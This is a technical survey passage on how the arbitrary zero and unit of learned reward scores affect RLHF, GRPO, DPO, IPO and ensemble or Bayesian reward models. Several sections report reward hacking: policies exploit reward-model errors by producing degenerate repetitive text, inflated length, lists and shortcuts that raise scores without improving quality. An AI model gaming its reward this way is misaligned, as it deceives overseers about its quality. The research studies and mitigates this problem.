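After each new answer, an *extended Kalman filter* updates the distribution of $z$. The filter predicts the probability of the answer, approximates the network with a linear function around the current mean, and shifts the mean based on the prediction error. It does not reprocess earlier answers. Updating this way took 12 minutes on average, compared with 13 hours for the sampler that drew last-layer weights.

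The filter models the randomness of a choice as normal noise with a constant variance of 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even choice. The filter therefore overstates the precision of close calls by a factor of more than three, and understates the precision of answers when the predicted probability is above about 92% or below about 8%. Zhou and Biyik report that performance was sensitive to the noise settings. With a wide prior and little noise, the network overfit the first few answers, and with a narrow prior and a lot of noise, it hardly learned. So this method, too, needs a suitable ratio of prior spread to noise, which they found by trying different values.

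Across 12 tasks, with 60 further comparisons in each, the filter predicted held-out choices better than an ensemble of five networks, a Laplace approximation and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of one network to imitate an ensemble. The last-layer sampler did about as well as the filter. The score was the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, which penalizes false confidence. In one comparison using 100 draws or networks per method, the filter scored −0.26, the ensemble −0.31 and dropout −0.72. Dropout did slightly worse than a model that always gives each option a 50% chance, which scores −0.69.

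Zhou and Biyik tested calibration separately, on one walking task with three runs. They used the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions into ten ranges of predicted probability and averages the differences between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The filter had the lowest error of the five methods and the second-best Brier score, behind an ensemble that selected its own questions. In diagrams that combine all 12 tasks, the filter and the last-layer sampler also had the lowest calibration error.

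The calibration errors are harder to interpret because the preferred segment always comes second in the data. Zhou and Biyik say this is why their diagrams cover only half the range of probabilities. If they grouped pairs by the model's confidence in its predicted winner, the order does not matter. If they grouped pairs by the probability of the second segment, the observed frequency would be 100% in every group, and the calibration error would equal 1 minus the score that Wang and colleagues used. The half range suggests that they grouped by confidence. The Brier score does not depend on how pairs are grouped.

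These tests also avoid much of the difficulty with scale. A Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 7$ generated the answers from normalised rewards, and between 5% and 15% of the answers favoured the worse segment, which limits how large the fitted rewards can be. The fitted models also had the correct form of link function. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from real crowd workers, none of the methods predicted the choices well, and choosing questions actively was no better than choosing them at random. They think the likely reason is that the workers had different preferences, since their method assumes a single annotator.

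Zhou and Biyik also trained robot policies on the rewards from all five methods. The policies performed about equally well, even though some reward models predicted held-out choices much better than others.

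## Training a language model on a reward with no fixed zero or unit

When developers train a language model on a reward, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, because training balances the reward against a penalty for changing the model. Pairwise comparisons only partly determine those sizes, since they don't fix the zero point for each prompt, and the unit often depends on when the reward model stopped training.

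### A separate zero for every prompt

Because annotators nearly always compare responses to the same prompt, adding any function $C(x)$ of the prompt to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. A dataset with 30,000 prompts therefore leaves 30,000 constants undetermined, one per prompt. The network still gives each response a definite score, but the constant in that score comes from the network's starting weights and from what it learned on other prompts.

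The constants do not affect the choice when a program picks the best of several responses to one prompt. They also cancel out when a developer compares two language models by their average reward on the same prompts.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt matters when a developer filters training data by score. Suppose a reward model scores two answers about tablecloths at 7 and 6, and two poems at 2 and −1. A filter that keeps everything above 5 keeps both answers and neither poem. Adding 5 to the score of every poem fits comparisons between responses to the same prompt equally well, but the filter then keeps the better poem too. A fixed threshold for blocking bad responses has the same problem. Averages over different prompts can also be misleading. With the original scores, if users stop asking for poems and start asking about tablecloths, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 6.5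 although no response has improved.

If annotators also compared responses to different prompts, and these comparisons connected all the prompts, only one unknown shift would remain, shared by every prompt. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt, and they argue that cross-prompt comparisons can produce better reward models. But annotators would have to judge, for example, whether an answer serves its question better than a poem serves its request, and they may do this less consistently than they compare two poems.

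### Trading reward against divergence

In RLHF, the language model in training is called the *policy*, written $\pi$. For each prompt, developers usually maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\lambda$ is a positive coefficient. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

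$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\lambda}.$$

This is because the objective can be written in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Adding $C(x)$ to the rewards multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so the solution stays the same and the missing zero for each prompt is harmless here too. The unit does matter unless $\lambda$ is rescaled with it, because the solution depends only on $r/\lambda$. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

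Ana picks A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.99 in a Bradley–Terry model with $s = 1$. Suppose the starting model writes only these two answers, each half the time. With a coefficient of $\lambda = 1$, the trained policy writes A 73% of the time, as often as Ana picks it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it writes A 99.995% of the time. A developer who sets the coefficient therefore decides how far the policy exaggerates the annotators' preferences, and the same coefficient can have a quite different effect with another reward model whose scores are twice as large.

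### Three scores with the same ranking

Suppose the starting model writes three responses with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 1 and 10. The table shows how often the trained policy would write each response.

| Scores | Coefficient $\lambda$ | Worst response | Middle response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
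| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.01% | 99.98% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 6.88 | 15.5% | 18.0% | 66.5% |

With a coefficient of 1, the policy writes the best response about 67% of the time under the first set of scores and almost always under the scores 0, 1 and 10. Raising the coefficient to 6.88 brings the probability of the best response back to 66.5%, but the other two responses become nearly equally likely. Adjusting the coefficient can undo a change of scale, but not other monotone transformations.

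*Best-of-n sampling* avoids the problem. A program draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. Both sets of scores rank the responses in the same order, so the program keeps the same response under either. It returns the best response about 70% of the time with three draws ($1 - (2/3)^3$) and 98% of the time with ten. The number of draws controls how far the output moves from the starting model, and it does not need to be adjusted to the reward's unit.

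People would pick the best response over the middle one 73% of the time under the first set of scores and 99.99% of the time under the second. Repeating the comparison would therefore easily distinguish the two sets, but developers rarely collect repeated comparisons.

### Normalising all scores together

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots on comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They normalised the learned rewards to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation, noting that the comparisons left the position of the rewards "underdetermined". They also trained an ensemble of reward networks and normalised each network's scores before averaging them, so that a network with large scores would not dominate.

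A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), describes the reward model's scale as arbitrary. The mean and standard deviation of the model's rewards were recalculated every 100,000 steps, and the rewards were rescaled to a standard deviation of 0.05. That value was chosen by trial and error, and it mattered for stable training because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards.

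Normalisation lets developers reuse training settings from one reward model to the next. In the three-score example, normalising to a standard deviation of 1 gives the best response a share of 72% for the scores 0, 1 and 2, and 80% for 0, 1 and 10. The shares still differ because the relative spacing of the scores differs, and no shift or change of scale can remove that difference. Developers still have to choose the target standard deviation and the examples used to measure the scores' standard deviation. In games, the choice of a zero mean matters too. Knox and colleagues show that adding a constant to the reward for each step can change which behaviour is best when episodes vary in length.

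For language models, normalising rewards across prompts can make otherwise harmless shifts harmful. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 0, 1 and 2, and those to another score 100, 101 and 102. The standard deviation of all six scores is about 50, almost entirely because of the arbitrary difference between the prompts. After division, neighbouring responses differ by only 0.02, and with a coefficient of 1 the probability of the best response to each prompt rises from 33% to 34%. Without the shift of 100, the scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but normalisation would have raised that probability to 72%.

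### Setting zero at a reference

OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early language model trained to follow instructions with RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave up to 36 comparisons per prompt. Because adding the same constant to every reward does not change the loss, the developers chose a constant that gave labelers' example answers an average score of 0.

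Adding a constant to the reward can make the example answers score zero on average, but a single constant cannot set a separate zero for each prompt. If the example answers score 5 on one prompt and −5 on another, their average is already zero, so the adjustment leaves both scores as they are. The adjustment also does not change the reward's unit or the policy that maximises the objective.

The same work contains a rough check on the unit, because its labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, each labeler would pick the more popular response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of 1.6. A reward model whose typical gap on new pairs is 10 therefore almost certainly exaggerates how strongly people prefer one response to another.

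Developers can centre the scores for each prompt by adding a penalty to the reward model's loss. One version is a small multiple of $(r(x, y^{+}) + r(x, y^{-}))^2$, which is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite and does not affect the gap between them. If the network is flexible enough, the scores of the compared responses to each prompt end up centred on zero. Scores from different prompts then look comparable, but they are only comparable if the compared responses were equally good on average for every prompt.

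Penalising $r(x, y^{+})^2 + r(x, y^{-})^2$ instead also shrinks the gap between the two rewards. Unanimous choices would otherwise produce infinite gaps. The penalty keeps the gaps finite, but their size then depends largely on its weight. For a single comparison fitted on its own, the gap is about 3.4 with a weight of 0.01 and 5.2 with a weight of 0.001.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Centring alone does not change what the policy learns to write, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, also change the shape of the reward. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. They want the policy to write each response in proportion to how often the starting model writes it, times the probability that it is good. With a coefficient of 1, the exponential in the solution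 produces exactly this if the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

$$u(x, y) = \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))}}.$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the score of the reference response. Any constant specific to the prompt appears in both scores and cancels.

The transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw reward well below the reference and flattens out above it. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With a coefficient of 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues argue that if the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between two such responses, and a reward model could hardly detect it reliably. In the three-score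 example, with the middle response as reference, the best response gets a probability of 49% under the scores 0, 1 and 2, and 57% under 0, 1 and 10.

The transformation also helps to combine rewards. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum. After the transformation, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that a response is both helpful and harmless, if the two judgements are independent. Training would then favour the first response by a factor of 1.8.

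Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness and, for helpfulness, the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on each reward at several divergence coefficients. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every level of divergence. Two other models judged the wins, one of them trained on the same preference data as the reward model. The policy trained on the transformed reward also relied less on shortcuts that the reward model rewarded, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

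Neither part of the transformation improved training by itself. Using the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference score of 0 made results worse, because the score of a mediocre response can be far above zero on one prompt and far below it on another. Adding 7 to the scores 0, 1 and 2, for example, would make all three transformed rewards nearly equal, so the policy would barely change.

The method removes the arbitrary zero, but developers have to decide how good a response must be. If they set the reference at a percentile of the starting model's scores, the standard is low on prompts where all of that model's responses are bad. The unit still matters because the formula is correct only if differences between scores are in Bradley–Terry units. If the fitted scores are twice as large as they should be, the formula gives a probability of 12% for a response that people prefer to the reference 27%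 of the time.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper (2024), normalises rewards separately for each prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, the program scores them, and each response gets an *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

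Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the advantages, so the reward's zero and unit don't matter. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02.

Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group can also discard information. If the comparisons are equally noisy on every prompt, rewards learned with the Bradley–Terry loss have an arbitrary zero for each prompt but share one unit across prompts. A gap of 1 between two responses to one prompt then means that annotators clearly prefer one of them, while a gap of 0.01 on another prompt means they have almost no preference. Subtracting the group mean removes only the arbitrary constant, but dividing by the spread also makes the two prompts count equally. The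 division is easier to defend if the noise varies between prompts, because the gaps are then in different units.

Group normalisation can change a model's behaviour when there are three possible rewards. Suppose the model receives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and $-c$ for an error. If it declines in seven of a group of eight responses and is wrong in the other, the advantages are 0.38 for declining and −2.65 for the error, whether $c$ is 1 or 100. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) reports that Che and colleagues proved that when the model rarely answers, group normalisation can remove the effect of the penalty's size and change the point at which answering becomes worthwhile.

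Much of the debate about this division concerns tasks with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, warns that the formula gives the most weight to prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. This is true of single responses but not of a prompt's total weight. In a group of eight with one wrong answer, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for each wrong answer in an evenly split group. But the absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3 in the first group and 8 in the evenly split one. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. The division therefore reduces the ratio between the totals, but the evenly split group still has the larger one.

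*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact effect for large groups. If $p$ is the success rate on a prompt, training without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards raises the average of $p$, while GRPO raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Under GRPO, an extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much at a 1% success rate as at 50%.

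In small groups, dividing by the spread can matter less than the loss of signal when all the responses get the same reward. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used groups of eight and found that hard prompts contributed to an update 2.1 times per run on average, and easy ones 5.3 times. When they did contribute, dividing by the spread enlarged the updates for hard prompts by only 17% more than for easy ones.

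Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a version that keeps the subtraction and drops the division. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that its advantages equal, up to a constant factor, those of RLOO, an older method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The size of the rewards matters again under either method, so developers who drop the division need another way to set the unit.

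Published practice in 2026 is mixed. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, and *ReMaRL* (2026) both keep the division. ReMaRL leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate policy that decides which hidden words to reveal and which to hide again. It adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. *C-MORAL* (2026), on designing molecules, divides each of several rewards by its own spread so that a reward with large values does not dominate the others. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO. Most of these rewards come from programs that check or measure a result, so this work provides little evidence about which method suits rewards learned from human comparisons.

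### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two responses. Substituting the first term into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the policy and the starting model. The policy therefore acts as its own reward model, with implicit reward $\lambda \log(\pi/\pi_0)$.

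For each reward function, exactly one choice of prompt-specific constants makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1, and DPO uses that choice. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this choice loses nothing the comparisons could have determined. An implicit reward of zero means that training has left the probability of a response unchanged, not that the response is of average quality, so implicit rewards for different prompts are no more comparable than ordinary rewards.

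DPO has the same problem with the unit. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of A against B by $e^{0.99/\lambda}$. This factor is 2.7 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 21,000 when $\lambda = 0.1$. Because the loss fixes the noise scale at $s = 1$, the choice of $\lambda$ again determines how much training exaggerates the preferences.

If every annotator prefers A, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is infinite, and the optimal policy never writes B, however large the penalty coefficient. Azar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that small samples often produce such unanimity by chance. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour A about half the time. Ordinary RLHF has the same problem in theory, but Azar and colleagues suggest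 that in practice its reward model underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite and the penalty effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can still stop training early.

### Identity preference optimisation

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that RLHF and DPO effectively maximise the log odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. Their alternative, *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), maximises the probability of winning against a randomly drawn response, minus the same divergence penalty. This probability can never exceed 1, so unanimous comparisons cannot overwhelm the penalty. The loss on one comparison is

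$$\left(\log \frac{\pi(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{+} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-} \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\lambda}\right)^2.$$

Training stops pushing the two responses apart once it has raised the log odds of the chosen one by $1/(2\lambda)$, because pushing them further apart would increase the loss.

Suppose there are only two responses, the starting model generates them equally often, and everyone prefers the first. The table compares the policies that minimise the two losses.

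| Coefficient $\lambda$ | Share of preferred response, DPO | Share of preferred response, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

Azar and colleagues also tested both methods by gradient descent on three possible responses, one of which had beaten both others. DPO moved towards writing only the winning response at every coefficient they tried, while IPO stayed close to the starting model when the coefficient was large. They ran no experiments on language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) later applied a variant of IPO to language models, on the grounds that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can dominate the divergence penalty.

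IPO avoids the missing unit by replacing the latent utility with an observable win rate. If annotators prefer the first response 73% of the time, the opposing verdicts partly cancel, and the target for the log odds becomes $(0.73 - 0.27)/(2\lambda) = 0.46/(2\lambda)$. But a response's win rate depends on which responses it is compared with. Adding many poor responses raises the win rates of mediocre ones, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the policy IPO learns depends on how developers sample the responses for comparison. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, its utilities do not depend on that sampling.

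The fixed margin can also be too small. If the starting model writes the rejected response ten times as often as the chosen one, a margin of 1 lowers that ratio only to 3.7. The loss is then zero, although the policy still favours the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this happens whenever the starting model's preference for the rejected response, in log odds, exceeds $1/(2\lambda)$. Later methods let the margin vary with the strength of the preference.

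Training with a bounded objective can still produce wrong rankings if the policy cannot represent the preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy with only one adjustable parameter. When one pair received 50 comparisons and each of the other pairs received five, both DPO and IPO ranked two of the responses in the wrong order.

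### Reward variance and the speed of training

Even with a fixed unit, two reward models that rank responses identically can differ in how quickly a policy learns from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines *reward variance* as the variance of the reward across the policy's own responses to a prompt. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how far apart the scores are.

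Suppose a policy produces two responses 49.5% of the time each and a third 1% of the time. One reward model scores them 0, 0.02 and 1, and another scores them 0, 0.98 and 1. The rankings and ranges are identical, but the second model's reward variance is about 25 times as high because it gives very different scores to the two common responses. Under the first model, most samples get nearly the same score, so they provide little training signal.

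Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. All else equal, reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by ten. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, because the inaccurate model scores one very good response much higher than all the others.

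Multiplying rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, so comparing reward models that use different units would mean little. Razin and colleagues therefore normalised all their reward models to the same scale before testing them. They used RLOO to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used a high-quality reward model instead of human judgement as the "ground truth". They trained five ordinary reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by compressing the differences between ground-truth scores while keeping the scores in the same order.

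| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% |

The ground-truth reward rose much more slowly when the policy trained on the compressed scores than when it trained on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself. After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and at 0.83 with the increase in the ground-truth reward. These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to train the policy, so they are weak evidence about how much accuracy matters among ordinary reward models.

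The advantage of high variance was also partly temporary. With longer training on the less accurate reward models, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to exploit their errors. Policies trained on accurate reward models usually reached a given ground-truth reward with less divergence from the starting model. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward but not in the ground-truth reward, because it was inaccurate.

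Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that separates the typical responses of one language model may give nearly equal scores to those of another, and in these experiments the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. A developer could enlarge the differences by multiplying all the scores by a constant, but this would also weaken the divergence penalty relative to the reward. Dividing by the spread of scores within each group of responses to the same prompt would enlarge the differences on prompts where they are small, but it would enlarge the reward model's errors there just as much.

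Reward variance does not matter for best-of-n sampling, where Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

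## Measuring uncertainty with several language reward models

A policy that trains for long enough on one reward model will find responses that the model overrates. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows an answer about a generous company that degenerated into phrases like "quality and quality". The reward model scored it at 7.1, while a larger reward model standing in for human judgement scored it at −0.9. The two models use different units, so the gap between their scores means little, but as training went on, the first model's scores kept rising while the second's fell sharply.

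Developers use ensembles to make such exploitation harder. If several reward models make different mistakes, they should disagree about a response that only one of them overrates, and the developer can lower its reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of the ensemble's members. One takes the average $\bar r$, and one takes the lowest score. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance:

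$$\bar r - \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (r_i - \bar r)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last two rules work as intended only if the members' scores share a zero, and all three need a common unit.

### Members with different zeros

Suppose one member's scores are always 5 higher than another's. The two members predict the same probabilities for every comparison, yet their scores for each response have a variance of 6.25. The lowest score always comes from the second member, so the first has no effect on the minimum.

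If this were the only difference, the variance penalty would be harmless because it would lower every reward by the same amount, but it becomes harmful when the members also differ in how they score quality. In the table, the first member scores response A one point higher than response B, the second scores them equally, and $\kappa$ is 0.5.

| | Scores for A | Scores for B | Reward for A | Reward for B |
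|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common zero | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| First member shifted by 5 | 6 and 0 | 5 and 0 | −1.50 | −0.63 |

After the shift, B gets the higher reward although neither member scores it above A. The first member's scores were already too high, so the extra point it gives A widens the apparent disagreement. The average avoids this problem because shifting the members adds the same constant to every response's average score.

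### Members with different units

The size of a reward model's scores depends partly on when its training stopped, so ensemble members can also end up with scores on different scales. A member with doubled scores counts twice as much in the average, which is why Wang, Branke and Poloczek rescaled their networks before averaging them.

Different units can also reverse a ranking that all members agree on. Suppose the second member's scores are always twice the first's. They score one response at 5 and 10, and a better one at 10 and 20. The averages are 7.5 and 15, but the variances are 6.25 and 25. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the worse response gets a reward of 4.4 and the better one gets 2.5.

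Even if all members share a unit, the right value of $\kappa$ depends on that unit. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the average by ten and the variance by 100, so the same $\kappa$ penalises disagreement ten times as heavily relative to the reward. Penalising the standard deviation instead avoids this, because it grows in proportion to the scores.

### Giving the members a common zero and unit

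A developer can remove the arbitrary zero point in each reward model's scores by subtracting that model's score for a reference response to the same prompt. If two models score a response at 7 and 2, and the reference at 6 and 1, both differences are 1 and the disagreement disappears. But if the models disagree only about the reference, every other response will look uncertain. The average score of several responses to the prompt is a steadier reference.

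To put the ensemble members on a common scale, the developer can subtract each member's average score for each prompt, then divide the results by that member's standard deviation, calculated over many prompts. Standardising the scores over all prompts at once would leave each prompt's separate constant in place. Using one standard deviation per member preserves the contrast between prompts where one response is clearly better and prompts where the responses are close, but it erases real differences in how confident the members are.

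Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measure the variance of the ensemble members' choice probabilities instead of their scores. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores leaves its choice probabilities unchanged, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores doesn't affect the variance, but differences in scale between members still do.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the lowest or median score across ensemble members is meaningless if the members' scores for a prompt are shifted by different constants. They therefore centre each member's scores during training by penalising $(r(x, y^{+}) + r(x, y^{-}))^2$ with a weight of 0.01. This gives all members roughly the same zero on the training prompts, and on new prompts to the extent that they generalise in the same way. Reward models trained on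 labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need this step because the labels fix the zero.

### Experiments with ensembles, 2022–2023

Gleave and Irving trained several reward models to predict which of two summaries people preferred, and wanted to use disagreement between the models to decide which comparisons to send to annotators. Each model started from the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, and was trained on a random half of the comparisons, each counted twice. None of the three selection rules they tried did significantly better than random selection when choosing 4,096 comparisons.

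To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its choice probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those probabilities, and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. The arbitrary constant that can be added to each model's rewards cannot explain the weak correlation, because it cancels in choice probabilities. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

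Coste and colleagues had more success using ensembles to prevent exploitation. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human judges, to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models, which shared the same pretrained model and training data but differed in their randomly initialized final layers and the order of their training examples.

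They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, the 7-billion-parameter judge's final scores were up to about 75% higher for the ensembles' picks than for those of the average single model. Responses picked by the average score eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew, while those picked by the two cautious rules did not. The final differences between the rules were small. Against single models, the average won 57.8% of the time, the lowest score 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%.

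In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented exploitation when combined with a divergence penalty of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the quality of the final policy.

Coste and colleagues don't describe any step that gives the members a common zero or unit. The shifts may have been small because the members were so similar, or the cautious rules may have worked despite them. The experiment also can't detect a mistake that the members share with the judge, because the judge's scores define what counts as good.

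Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the responses that optimisation selects. When the largest models (3 billion parameters) each picked the best of 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining agreed 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining agreed only 40% of the time.

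The table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. The reward models that selected the responses again have 3 billion parameters, and they selected from 64 summaries or 32 helpful answers.

| Score used to select the response | Summaries | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% | 77.9% |
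| Five fine-tuning seeds, average score | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, average score | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, average minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Different pretraining helped, which supports Gleave and Irving's explanation. The cautious rules did slightly worse than the average, even though the members had a common zero. They did better only with smaller reward models on the summaries. A developer selecting responses may therefore lose little by using the average, which needs no common zero, but measuring how uncertain a score is does require one.

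In reinforcement learning, the members of each ensemble still shared some errors. About 8% of the helpful answers in the training comparisons were lists, but a policy trained on the ensemble produced lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became short and left out numbers. Since every member favoured these changes, neither penalising disagreement nor choosing a better zero or unit could prevent them.

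Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute, so later work looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear output layers on one shared network performed about as well as three separate networks. The two kinds of ensemble had different reward scales, which was one reason the paper plotted their results separately. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which linear layers were less effective than ensembles built with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which trains small additions to a network's weight matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

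### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model can estimate uncertainty from a single trained network. Yang and colleagues trained a reward model with LoRA, then used the Laplace approximation to fit a normal distribution around the trained LoRA weights. This gives each response a variance as well as a score. They then subtracted a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation from the score.

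The variance of a raw score includes uncertainty about its arbitrary zero. This is easiest to see in a simpler model described by *RewardUQ* (2026), where only the last, linear layer is uncertain. If $z$ is the vector of features that the network computes for a response, the variance of the score is

$$z^\top H^{-1} z, \qquad H = \alpha I + \sum (z^{+} - z^{-})(z^{+} - z^{-})^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the training comparisons and $1/\alpha$ is the prior variance of each weight. The comparisons enter $H$ only through differences between two responses to the same prompt. A feature that describes the topic of the prompt cancels, so its weight keeps its prior variance, however many comparisons the annotators make.

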